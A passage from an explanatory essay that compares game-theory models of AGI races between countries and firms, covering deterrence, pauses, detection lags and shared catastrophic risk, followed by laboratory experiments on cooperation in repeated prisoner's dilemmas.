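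These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the value of a head start so that racing companies spend half of their computing power on research. The prize has to explain most of the racing in that scenario because the model's other motives are too weak. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the prize explains less than half of the gap between racing and the common limit, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes.

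### If the odds of AGI change

Of the limits Abraham and colleagues list for their model, the fixed value of p may be the most important. AGI should become more likely to arrive in the next round as research accumulates. If both countries can foresee a date after which p will stay below 0.38, they will race from the start by backward induction, as in Benoît and Krishna's example of a falling discount factor. This applies only where the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 16, restraint remains an equilibrium even in the last round.

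In the model, acceleration also has no effect on p, the chance of AGI arriving in a round, so racing changes who is likely to win but not when AGI arrives. If racing did bring AGI sooner, betrayal would be more attractive because the other country would have less time to respond. For example, if p is 0.5 at the baseline pace, restraint fails when acceleration by either country raises it to 0.75.

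In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) lets the available time change as a pause goes on. Two countries pause development, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a secret program could advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, but fewer than six if it started two years later. Cooperation requires about seven months' warning, so it becomes unsustainable after 19 months, even though neither country has gained any ground. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Even when the pause is sustainable, it also requires trust, because mutual racing is an equilibrium too.

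Abraham and colleagues also assume that AGI is certain to arrive eventually, which means a betrayal is bound to end in a dangerous AGI. If the technology might never work, c would be a weaker deterrent, and cooperation would depend more on the interim returns.

They also treat the countries as equals that agree about the risks. Suppose that in the one-shot game one country estimates c at 10 and the other at 20. The first accelerates whatever its rival does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but if it knows the first country's view, it will accelerate too. One optimistic government is therefore enough to start the race, even if it is reassured about its rival's intentions. It would hold back only if it came to see the danger as greater or expected less from winning.

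### Repetition that makes rivalry worse

In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition. He models the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each country's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike, each of which strengthens the incentives to compete. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds cumulative dangers, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of the technology.

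Repeating a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs in every round cannot make it worse for the players, because each can always defect and get at least the payoff from mutual defection. Repetition can do harm only if something carries over from one round to the next. For example, sabotage could leave a rival weaker in every later round. A country would then gain more from sabotage the longer it expected the rivalry to last, just as the more patient state attacked in the earlier example of shifting power.

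Abraham and colleagues assume that a country's lead does not grow as it keeps accelerating. In their model, a country that has accelerated for five rounds is no closer to AGI, and no further ahead of its rival, than one that has just begun. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but it also makes cooperation easier to sustain. Real developers keep what they learn, so a betrayal may leave the betrayer ahead even if the rival detects it and responds.

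### Does a greater risk deter racing?

In Abraham and colleagues' model, a larger shared loss makes restraint easier to sustain. Tan (2025, revised 2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, seems to find the opposite, that a greater potential catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which countries race against their own interests.

Tan considers the moment when AGI is ready to deploy. It is worth V to the country that deploys it first, which pays a cost of I to do so. The system is safe with probability π. If it is not, both countries suffer a loss of D. Suppose V is 30, I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 100, and the follower gets no share of the benefits. The country that deploys can expect

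0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −6,

and the follower can expect −0.2 × 100 = −20. Deploying is 14 points better than following, although it brings an expected loss.

The expected loss from ruin is 20 points for both countries, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. A country prefers leading whenever V is above I/π, or 12.5. But it can expect to gain from deploying only if V is above (10 + 20)/0.8 = 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D is 1,000 instead of 100, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5.

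Countries deploy above 12.5 in both cases, so the larger D causes no extra racing here, but it widens the range over which they deploy at a loss. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find something similar in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

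Tan attributes the result to his assumption that ruin is shared equally, but Abraham and colleagues assume that too. The two papers differ in what they assume happens if a country waits. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy an equally dangerous system. He leaves out the case in which neither deploys, because he treats the race as already under way and the rival's acceleration as the default. His own comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much this matters, because there he assumes that a country that holds its fire survives, which makes waiting worth 0 instead of −20. With the same numbers, the threshold for striking first would be 37.5 and would rise with D.

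Suppose each country gets 0 if both wait. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first.

| | Other waits | Other deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0, 0 | −20, −6 |
| **Deploy** | −6, −20 | −13, −13 |

Every case inside the suicide region, including this one, is a stag hunt. Deploying brings a loss there, so waiting is best if the other country waits, but leading is still better than following if the other deploys. A country needs to be about 54% (7/13) confident that the other will wait. If D is 1,000, waiting is still 7 points worse than deploying when the other deploys, but it is now 186 points better when the other waits, so the required confidence drops to about 4%. A greater danger therefore makes restraint much easier if both countries can wait, but makes no difference if one of them is certain to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh, in whose model firms can pause, likewise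 find that a higher risk of disaster favors pacing.

The value of 0 for waiting may be too low. Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer with more research, so two countries that wait could deploy a better system later. The value is too high if waiting only postpones the same race.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious AI accident short of catastrophe, would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise the countries' estimates of D. This follows if each country is sure that the other will deploy. If they are unsure, the table above suggests that an accident could slow the race, because one that frightened both countries would make each more willing to wait and more confident that the other would wait too.

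The cancellation also fails if the countries disagree about whose system is safer. Suppose a country thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If D is 100, deploying first has an extra benefit of 10 points because it prevents the more dangerous deployment. This lowers the threshold for leading from 12.5 to 0, so the country would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth anything to it. The benefit grows with D, so the people who fear a catastrophe most may be the most eager to race. If the country instead thought its rival's system had a 90% chance of being safe, it would lead only if V were above 25, and a larger D would raise that threshold.

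Tan's remedies change the payoffs. One is a deposit that a country forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. To align the country's decision with the interests of both countries, the deposit would have to be twice the loss that ruin would cause each of them. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much in advance for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold for deploying.

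The other is to share the prize. If the follower received 40% of the benefits in the example with a D of 100, the suicide region would disappear, and neither country would deploy unless the two together could expect to gain. With a D of 1,000, the follower's share would need to be almost 49%. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a much smaller transfer could restore restraint because each country expected the other to hold back. More of the prize has to be shared when a country assumes that its rival will race.

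Tan thinks verification would have mixed effects without such sharing. Reliable monitoring would let both countries take their time while neither is close to AGI. Near the end of the race, though, a country that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

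## Models in which a disaster would ruin every competitor

In Tan's model, the fear of a shared disaster deters neither country, because each assumes the other will deploy. If each can instead hope that the other will hold back, the same fear gives both a reason not to deploy, even if they play the game only once.

### A trust problem without repetition

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing to superintelligence also make a race extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care most about their own survival. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they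 lost control of it. The few people who controlled it could also use it to overthrow their own government.

In Katzke and Futerman's model, a state that is sure its rival will not build superintelligence has no reason to build it either. In their illustration, two states that both refrain get 10 each, and two that both build get 1 each. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a stag hunt in which cooperation is easy, because refraining gains a state 8 points if its rival refrains and loses it only 1 if its rival builds. A state does better by refraining as long as it thinks the chance that its rival will refrain is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

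In another of their examples, which is much less encouraging, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% confident that China would too. So even when a race is a stag hunt, holding back can require more trust than rivals are likely to have.

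The argument also depends on states wanting security rather than dominance. Suppose a state values a disaster at 0 and mutual restraint at 1, and sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds. If it values a safe victory at more than about 1.11, it will build even when it is certain its rival won't, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

### Four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) varies the prize and the disaster separately. Each of two states either races or pauses. If a racing state reaches superintelligence first, there is a 15% chance of disaster. A pausing state puts safety first but can still get there first, and if it does, there is no disaster. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and if there is a disaster, each state loses C. In the harshest version the winner takes everything, so losing without a disaster is worth 0.

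In one of their main scenarios, a state that races while an equal rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Their formulas then imply that when C is above about 1.6, a state should pause if its rival pauses, and that when C is above about 8.9, it should pause even if its rival races. If one state is ahead, the leader and the laggard have different thresholds, which creates a fourth possibility.

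| World | Stable outcome | C for equal rivals | C if the leader has a 90% chance at equal pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

The Trust world is a stag hunt, and mutual pausing becomes easier to achieve as the disaster gets worse (as C rises). If C is 2, pausing is worthwhile for an equal rival only if it is at least 79% confident that the other will pause too. That threshold falls to 48% if C is 3 and 20% if C is 5.

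In the Subversion world, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and winning carefully prevents the disaster. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing, so it accepts the risk of disaster. Reassuring the laggard wouldn't help, because it already expects the leader to pause. It would stop racing only if it feared the disaster more or had less to gain from winning.

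A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause once C exceeds 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty in the model about what it takes to build superintelligence has about the same effect, because speed then affects who wins less.

Unlike Abraham and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues assume that a careful winner averts the disaster, so pausing can be the better choice whatever the rival does. They also let each state choose only once, but expect that in a longer game a state would pause until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of its rival.

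### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each choose a new speed between 0 and 1 at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more advanced firm's capability passes the threshold. Both firms then face a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends all their profits. The hazard can rise as that firm's capability gets further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

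A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both pace, meaning they move at speed g, each firm's profits grow at g(α − β). Development costs nothing.

Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would cause the same loss as the actual hazard in a race that starts at the safety threshold. They first look for equilibria in which firms respond only to current capabilities and the safety threshold. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

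| Effective hazard | In the example | Racing or pacing? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing is an equilibrium |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both are equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing is an equilibrium |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that both race with two that both pace. Profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when both race, so both firms prefer racing if the hazard is smaller than that. By racing alone, either firm can secure at least the payoff it would get if both raced, so neither would agree to pace forever when the hazard is below the cutoff.

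The upper cutoff applies to a firm that is ahead and expects its rival to race whatever happens. A leader that paces gives up growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The rival's progress is the same either way, so the cutoff doesn't depend on β. Above this cutoff, a leader would slow down for a while even if it knew its rival would always race.

The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β. Firms therefore have a trust problem only because each firm's progress hurts the other. If β were close to zero, almost any hazard high enough to make pacing better for both firms would also make a leader slow down alone.

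Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g were 3/4 instead of 1/2, they would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A constant hazard of 0.9 would then be high enough to rule out the racing equilibrium.

### The cost of slowing down first

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, where racing and pacing are both equilibria. One firm is at the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If it races, its expected payoff is 0.3448 per unit of its current profit flow. If it paces until the rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, its expected payoff is only 0.3396, because it has given up its lead for a short period of safety.

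If the rival instead starts pacing once it has caught up, the leader can expect about 0.370. Slowing down therefore gains 0.025 if the rival reciprocates and loses 0.005 if it doesn't, so the leader needs to be only about 17% confident that the rival will reciprocate.

The required confidence is low because the leader's profits are only about 35% higher than its rival's. If they were more than about 2.4 times as high, slowing down at once would earn the leader less than racing forever, even if the rival were certain to pace after catching up. A firm far enough ahead can therefore prefer the dangerous outcome even with no prospect of a final victory.

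Firms may also have waited too long to pause. During a pause, they remain exposed to the hazard until safety research catches up. In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms will pause only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold, or roughly an eighth of a unit of time ahead of safety research. If they are further ahead, they keep racing, because they would have to survive too long a wait before benefiting from pacing.

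### Why patience matters less

Here a rival can respond immediately, so a cheater doesn't get the first-round gain that makes patience important in a game with rounds. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, patience doesn't affect the two cutoffs.

Patience does matter if the hazard grows as firms get further ahead of safety, because patient firms care more about the dangerous later stages of a race. In the example, the hazard rises in proportion to how far ahead they are, and the firms discount the future at a rate of 3 per unit of time. Lowering the discount rate to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. Raising it to 7 instead lowers the effective hazard to about 0.47, so pacing is no longer an equilibrium.

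### The trigger strategy and the detection lag

Firms can also base their behavior on past play. Fudenberg and Koh show that a trigger strategy can sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. In the basic model, this condition is the same as the lower cutoff. The result holds only if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, because otherwise a firm might not want to carry out its threat to race.

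As the folk theorem would suggest, firms that can make such threats can also cooperate in other ways, some of them less safe than pacing. If the firms are patient enough and the hazard is moderate, both can do better by taking turns developing beyond the safety threshold, with each earning higher profits at the other's expense during its turn.

So far, each firm can see everything the other does. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new models stay hidden for a period L before it deploys them. A firm that stops pacing can race for that long before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but the firm that raced first keeps a lead of (1 − g)L.

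The table gives the longest lag at which the trigger strategy still works in the example, assuming a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag | Cheat's eventual profits relative to its rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 times |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 1.7 times |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 2.5 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | Not applicable |

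With a hazard of 0.9, pacing can survive even though a firm that cheated could build a lead that made its profits 2.5 times its rival's, because cheating would also start a race likely to end in disaster, which outweighs the larger profits. At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm would rather pace than race even if its rival never responded, so the length of the lag no longer matters.

Hidden development also makes patience more useful. With a constant hazard of 0.9, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 lengthens the tolerable lag from 0.61 to 0.98.

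Mutual racing is also an equilibrium in this version, whatever the lag and even at a high hazard, because a firm that slows down alone can't remove the danger from its rival's models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by letting an outside evaluator track firms' internal progress. That would make cheating less attractive, but the firms would still need to trust each other enough to start pacing.

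### When stopping is final

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down can speed up again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that each develop at full speed until they stop permanently. The danger comes only from development, as if a disaster would strike when the technology crossed some unknown level. Once both firms have stopped, they are safe and keep earning profits from what they have built.

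If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the technology's final level will fall between two limits. The lower limit is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything. The upper limit is the level at which it would stop if it believed, at every moment, that an equally advanced rival was about to stop. Such a firm always expects a little more progress to put it ahead, so it stops only when the hazard outweighs that gain.

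Neither firm goes past the upper limit because each knows that if it stopped there, the other would have no reason to continue and would stop too. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping. Backward induction favors restraint here, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round it leads to defection.

In one of their examples, firms compete for shares of a market, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit of progress. If market shares don't depend on who is ahead, the two limits are the same and the firms stop at about 1.0. If shares depend moderately on relative capability, the limits are about 1.9 and 3.5. Rival firms can therefore take the technology more than three times as far, but they still stop eventually.

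Delayed news can keep firms racing until disaster. Suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first then falls behind while the danger continues. In one example, mutual racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. With shorter delays, the firms always stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first, so both may race too far while they wait. If news arrives quickly enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

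### Trust, and news that arrives too quickly

Fudenberg and Koh then make each firm unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop racing. They treat the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being rational as trust. In their example, the technology is already so dangerous that two rational firms would like to stop immediately. Stopping together is worth 10 for each unit of current profit, and racing until disaster is worth about 1.2.

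Rational firms can stop at the same agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. With an average delay of 2 units of time, this creates three zones:

- Below 8.7% trust, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- Between 8.7% and 17%, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop together immediately and another in which they never stop. Neither is willing to go first.
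- Above 17%, a firm would be willing to stop first if its rival seemed likely to hold out, which limits the chance that two rational firms race forever. At 50% trust, that chance is at most about 4%.

These trust levels are low because the difference between 10 and 1.2 is so large. As in the Trust world, a terrible alternative makes it worth taking a chance on the rival.

Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner, but it can make stopping together harder. Suppose both firms are meant to stop now. Either could instead continue until it confirms that the other has stopped, and then stop too, but if both do this, neither will stop. Against a rational rival, waiting to check is worth 5.0, half as much as stopping together, when the average delay is 2.5. It is worth 6.4 when the average delay is 1.25. Waiting also protects a firm against a rival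 that never stops, so faster news makes waiting more tempting.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8.0% | 21% |
| 1.25 | 11% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 7.9% |

Two firms with 8.3% trust in each other can stop together when the average delay is 2.5. If the delay falls to 1.25, they have too little trust for either kind of cooperation and always race until disaster. If it falls to 0.5, stopping first becomes worthwhile, although with so little trust they might still race forever.

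Faster detection has no such drawback in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because a firm that has slowed down can resume racing if it finds that its rival has cheated. The firm can therefore cooperate first and check afterwards. When stopping is irreversible, a firm wants to check its rival before it commits. An agreement to pause AI development would normally be reversible. An agreement to dismantle data centers or destroy chips would be closer to irreversible, so better monitoring might have to come with a way to make both sides act at the same time.

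### Adding a prize that ends the contest

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that gets ahead earns more, but its rival can keep developing and earning as long as both survive. The models show how a shared danger can sustain restraint when no lead is decisive, but that doesn't answer people who expect the winner to take everything.

The model with hidden development can include a decisive lead if an undetected cheat also wins outright at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. The constant hazard stays at 0.9 and the discount rate at 3. Once the rival discovers the cheating and races too, neither can win outright. If victory is worth 2.5 times as much as permanent pacing, the longest tolerable lag in detecting cheating falls from 0.61 to 0.35. If victory is worth 25 times as much, it falls to about 0.05. Pacing can therefore survive a very large prize only if rivals discover cheating almost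 immediately. It could not survive if a single hidden advance were enough to win before anyone could respond.

In Gan's agreement game, a country can win by secretly breaking a pause in AI development. Each country gets 2.5 if both observe the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time, but only 1.0 if the other responds in time. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%. With a response window of 12 months, inspections that take 31 months on average to find a secret program would be enough.

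An agreement only has to make cheating unprofitable, and a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. The agreement would need much better monitoring if a government could not tolerate that risk, or if successful cheating were worth much more than 3.2.

Similar rivals also have less time to respond. If the follower in Gan's example had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up with a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterrence would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

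However, a follower that catches up may not stay ahead. In the same example, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first after it resumes development. Gan's game therefore applies when even a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because a country can use it before its rival recovers.

### When greater danger favors restraint, and when it favors racing

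A more dangerous technology favors pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and earlier stopping in the basic version of *Racing to Ruin*, because one firm's restraint may keep both safe. In Tan's model, a more dangerous technology only widens the range of conditions in which countries deploy at a loss, because each country expects its rival to deploy even if it waits.

If there is even a small chance that the rival will wait, the size of the disaster can change a country's decision. When both countries in Tan's example can wait and a disaster would do 100 points of harm, a country needs to be 54% confident that its rival will wait before it waits too. If the harm is 1,000 points, that threshold falls to 4%. A country that puts the chance of its rival waiting at 10% would therefore deploy in the first case and wait in the second.

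Whether greater danger encourages restraint therefore depends partly on timing. If countries can see each other's progress and respond before anyone deploys, each has some reason to expect its restraint to influence the other. Tan's assumption is more plausible at the very end of a race, when a rival may already have decided to deploy and it is too late to change its mind. The same government could reasonably favor pausing years before superintelligence and racing in the last weeks.

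Even firms that can respond to each other may race harder in a more dangerous world if stopping doesn't end the danger. Toward the end of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that remains dangerous after everyone stops developing it. A firm then weighs the profits from further progress against only the danger this progress adds. It also gives less weight to the future if it already expects a disaster.

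In their formula, the cost of further progress is the increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing hazard. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and each unit of progress raises the hazard by 0.05. If the existing hazard is 0.05, the cost is 0.05/0.15 = 0.33, and a firm whose profits grow at a rate of 0.25 per unit of its own progress will stop. If the existing hazard is 0.3, the cost is 0.05/0.4 = 0.125, and the same firm will continue, because it is already less likely to survive to earn future profits and so has less to lose from the extra danger.

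This effect is weaker when safety research continues during a pause, because the existing danger then falls over time. So the effect of greater danger also depends on how much of the risk comes from building stronger systems and how much from having them. In the main scenario, Gan assumes, rather than estimates, that half of the risk comes from each.

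## What people and language models do in laboratory games

In the game-theory models, players look ahead, weigh what they could gain or lose, and act accordingly. Since the 1970s, experimenters have tested part of this assumption by paying people to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with different chances of another round. More recently, researchers have had people and language models play a simplified AI race.

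### A random ending and a known one

Experimenters cannot run an endless game, so they end it at random. After each round, a die roll or a computer's random draw determines whether there is another, and the players know the odds. With a 75% chance of another round, a game lasts four rounds on average. Because players receive all their money at the end of the session, this probability serves as the discount factor.

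Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978. When they raised the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90%, cooperation in the first round rose from 19% to 36%. In their second study, which used different payoffs, people cooperated more at a 50% chance than at 90%. Participants played only one game in each condition, against a preset strategy rather than another person.

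A higher chance of another round also makes the average game longer, and people might cooperate more in long games even if they knew when the end would come. Dal Bó separated the two effects in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), using 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some played games that ended at random, and others played games with a fixed number of rounds equal to the average length of the random games. The table shows the share of players who cooperated in each round, excluding the first three games, while players were still learning.

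| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of another round | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

In single-round games, about 10% of players cooperated. Cooperation fell to roughly that rate in the fourth round among players who knew it was the last. These players also cooperated less in the first round than players who didn't know which round would be last, even though both groups could expect the same number of rounds.

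The gap seems to exist because the known ending itself discouraged people from cooperating, since both kinds of game require the same confidence in the other player. With Dal Bó's payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile if the other player is at least about one-third likely to cooperate, whether the game lasts exactly four rounds or has a random length that averages four. The threshold is the same because a trigger player and a constant defector can expect the same totals in both games.

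Dal Bó also used two payoff tables to test the equilibrium threshold. At a 50% chance of another round, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium with the first table (threshold 45%) but not with the second (54%). Both students cooperated in 19% of rounds with the first table and 3% with the second. Cooperation becomes risk-dominant at a 2/3 chance with both tables, so the risk-dominance threshold doesn't explain the difference. Even when mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, most pairs did not achieve it.

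### Which threshold people follow

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave people much more practice. Each of 266 students at New York University played between 23 and 77 repeated games, changing partners after each game. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 50 points and the cooperator got 12. Two defectors each got 25. Depending on the session, two cooperators each got 32, 40 or 48, and the chance of another round was 50% or 75%. The last two columns give the share of players who cooperated in the first round of a game.

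| Chance of another round | Reward for mutual cooperation | Required confidence | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | None is enough | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 50% | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 75% | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 75% | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 75% | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

In their first game, people took little account of how likely the game was to continue. At a reward of 40, fewer of them cooperated when it was likely to continue than when it was equally likely to continue or stop. Across all games, cooperation was more common where it required less confidence that the other player would cooperate, with one small exception.

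The effect of practice depended on whether cooperation was an equilibrium and whether it was risk-dominant. When cooperation was not an equilibrium, its rate fell from 29% in the earliest games to 6% after more than a hundred rounds of play. When it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, the rate fell from 31% to 22%. When it was both, the rate rose from 47% to 71%.

Even above the higher threshold, where cooperation was risk-dominant, players cooperated less in the last game than in the first in three of nine sessions. Only the most favorable condition, where players needed just 16% confidence that their partner would cooperate, produced high cooperation in every session. Groups playing by identical rules could end up with very different levels of cooperation, partly because people learned from the partners they happened to meet. Players were 7 to 34 percentage points more likely to open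 a game with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. They were also generally more likely to cooperate after a long game than after a short one, although chance alone determined each game's length.

Experienced players rarely seem to have used the trigger strategy. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that constant defection and Tit for Tat together account for about 80% of play late in the sessions. Unlike the trigger strategy, Tit for Tat allows players to resume cooperating after a defection.

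For a later survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 decisions. By the seventh game, 49% of players opened with cooperation where it was an equilibrium, compared with 14% where it was not. When the same games are split by whether cooperation was risk-dominant, the figures are 56% and 16%. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as often as they do in one-shot games. Risk dominance is therefore the better predictor of where cooperation becomes common, although the 2011 experiment found somewhat more cooperation where it was only an equilibrium (22%) than where it was neither (6%).

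Above the higher threshold, cooperation still depends on the required confidence. In two of the pooled experiments, the chance of another round was 87.5% and cooperation was risk-dominant. About 86% of players cooperated in the experiment that required 5% confidence, but only about a third did in the one that required 35%. The main difference was that the sucker's payoff was much worse in the second experiment, so people seem to care about the risk of cooperating alone.

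In the earlier illustration of a decisive lead, with a prize of 40 points, cooperation remained an equilibrium until betrayal had a 12.5% chance of winning the contest. If rivals behaved like experienced students, cooperation would already be rare when that chance was near 6.25%, the point where cooperation stops being risk-dominant, and it would probably begin to weaken before then. This is an extrapolation, because no player in the pooled experiments could win outright by betraying a partner.

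### First-time players

The survey also explains why the early experiments found so little. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the pooled data to estimate how much cooperation would increase, with payoffs like those of Roth and Murnighan, if the chance of another round rose from about 10% to about 90%. They estimated an increase of 13 percentage points in a player's first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth.

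Rivals in AI will not get fifteen attempts. If they resemble people in their first game, the expected length of the contest may affect them much less than the theory implies, whether it grows or shrinks. Governments have other experience, such as earlier arms races and trade disputes, but those games had different payoffs.

People may also treat patience and the chance of another round differently, although the discount factor combines them. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) created the same discount factor in several ways in the laboratory, and found that people defected more and used the trigger strategy less when they expected to interact for longer. A short contest between patient rivals might therefore go differently from a long contest between impatient ones.

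### When everyone knows the end

Backward induction predicts that players who know which round is last will defect from the first round. Earlier experimenters disagreed about whether people learn to do this. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found that cooperation broke down earlier as players gained experience, while James Andreoni and John Miller found that it broke down later.

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) reanalyzes five earlier experiments with 340 participants and reports a new one. Beginners often switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice, they learned to cooperate until a certain round, as long as the other player did too, and then defect for good, which reduced early defections. But once people were playing this way, they began to defect a little sooner from one game to the next, as backward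 induction would suggest. Whether cooperation seemed to be growing or unraveling depended on which of these two effects was stronger.

First-round cooperation depended heavily on the length of the game. Almost nobody cooperated in the first round of two-round games. First-round cooperation was low and declining in four-round games, but it grew as players gained experience in games of eight or ten rounds.

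One explanation is that people find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. Another is that cooperation is worth more in a longer game. With the payoffs of the running example, to choose the trigger strategy over constant defection, a player must be 100% confident that the other player will also choose it in a two-round game, 33% confident in a four-round game and 11% confident in a ten-round game. Embrey and colleagues ran a new experiment in which they changed the number of rounds but adjusted the payoffs to keep the value of cooperation the same. First-round cooperation stayed at similar levels, which favors the second explanation.

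They also used a learning model to simulate much longer play. Cooperation kept declining, but so slowly that in favorable conditions much of it could survive even after long experience. A known end therefore harms cooperation less in practice than in theory. Two rivals who both expected AGI in ten years could cooperate for most of that time if they behaved like these participants. But people stop cooperating near the end, and the last rounds of an AI race may be the most dangerous.

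People also seem to expect this breakdown. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they thought the other player would do next. Their answers were generally accurate, with some systematic errors, and they expected behavior to develop differently depending on whether the game had a known or an uncertain end. But their beliefs about each other's overall strategies varied a lot, so two people who needed the same confidence to cooperate in a game could differ in whether they had it.

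### Partners, signals and messages

People cooperate much more when they keep the same partner. John Duffy and Jack Ochs compared pairs who stayed together, with a 90% chance of another round, to people who met a new partner in every round. The fixed pairs cooperated 55% of the time, compared with 6% for people who changed partners. Two large powers are like the fixed pairs because they keep dealing with each other.

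Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette showed players only an unreliable signal of how their partner had acted. Players cooperated more when the signal was more accurate. This agrees with the theory of detection lags, although an unreliable signal is a different problem from a late one.

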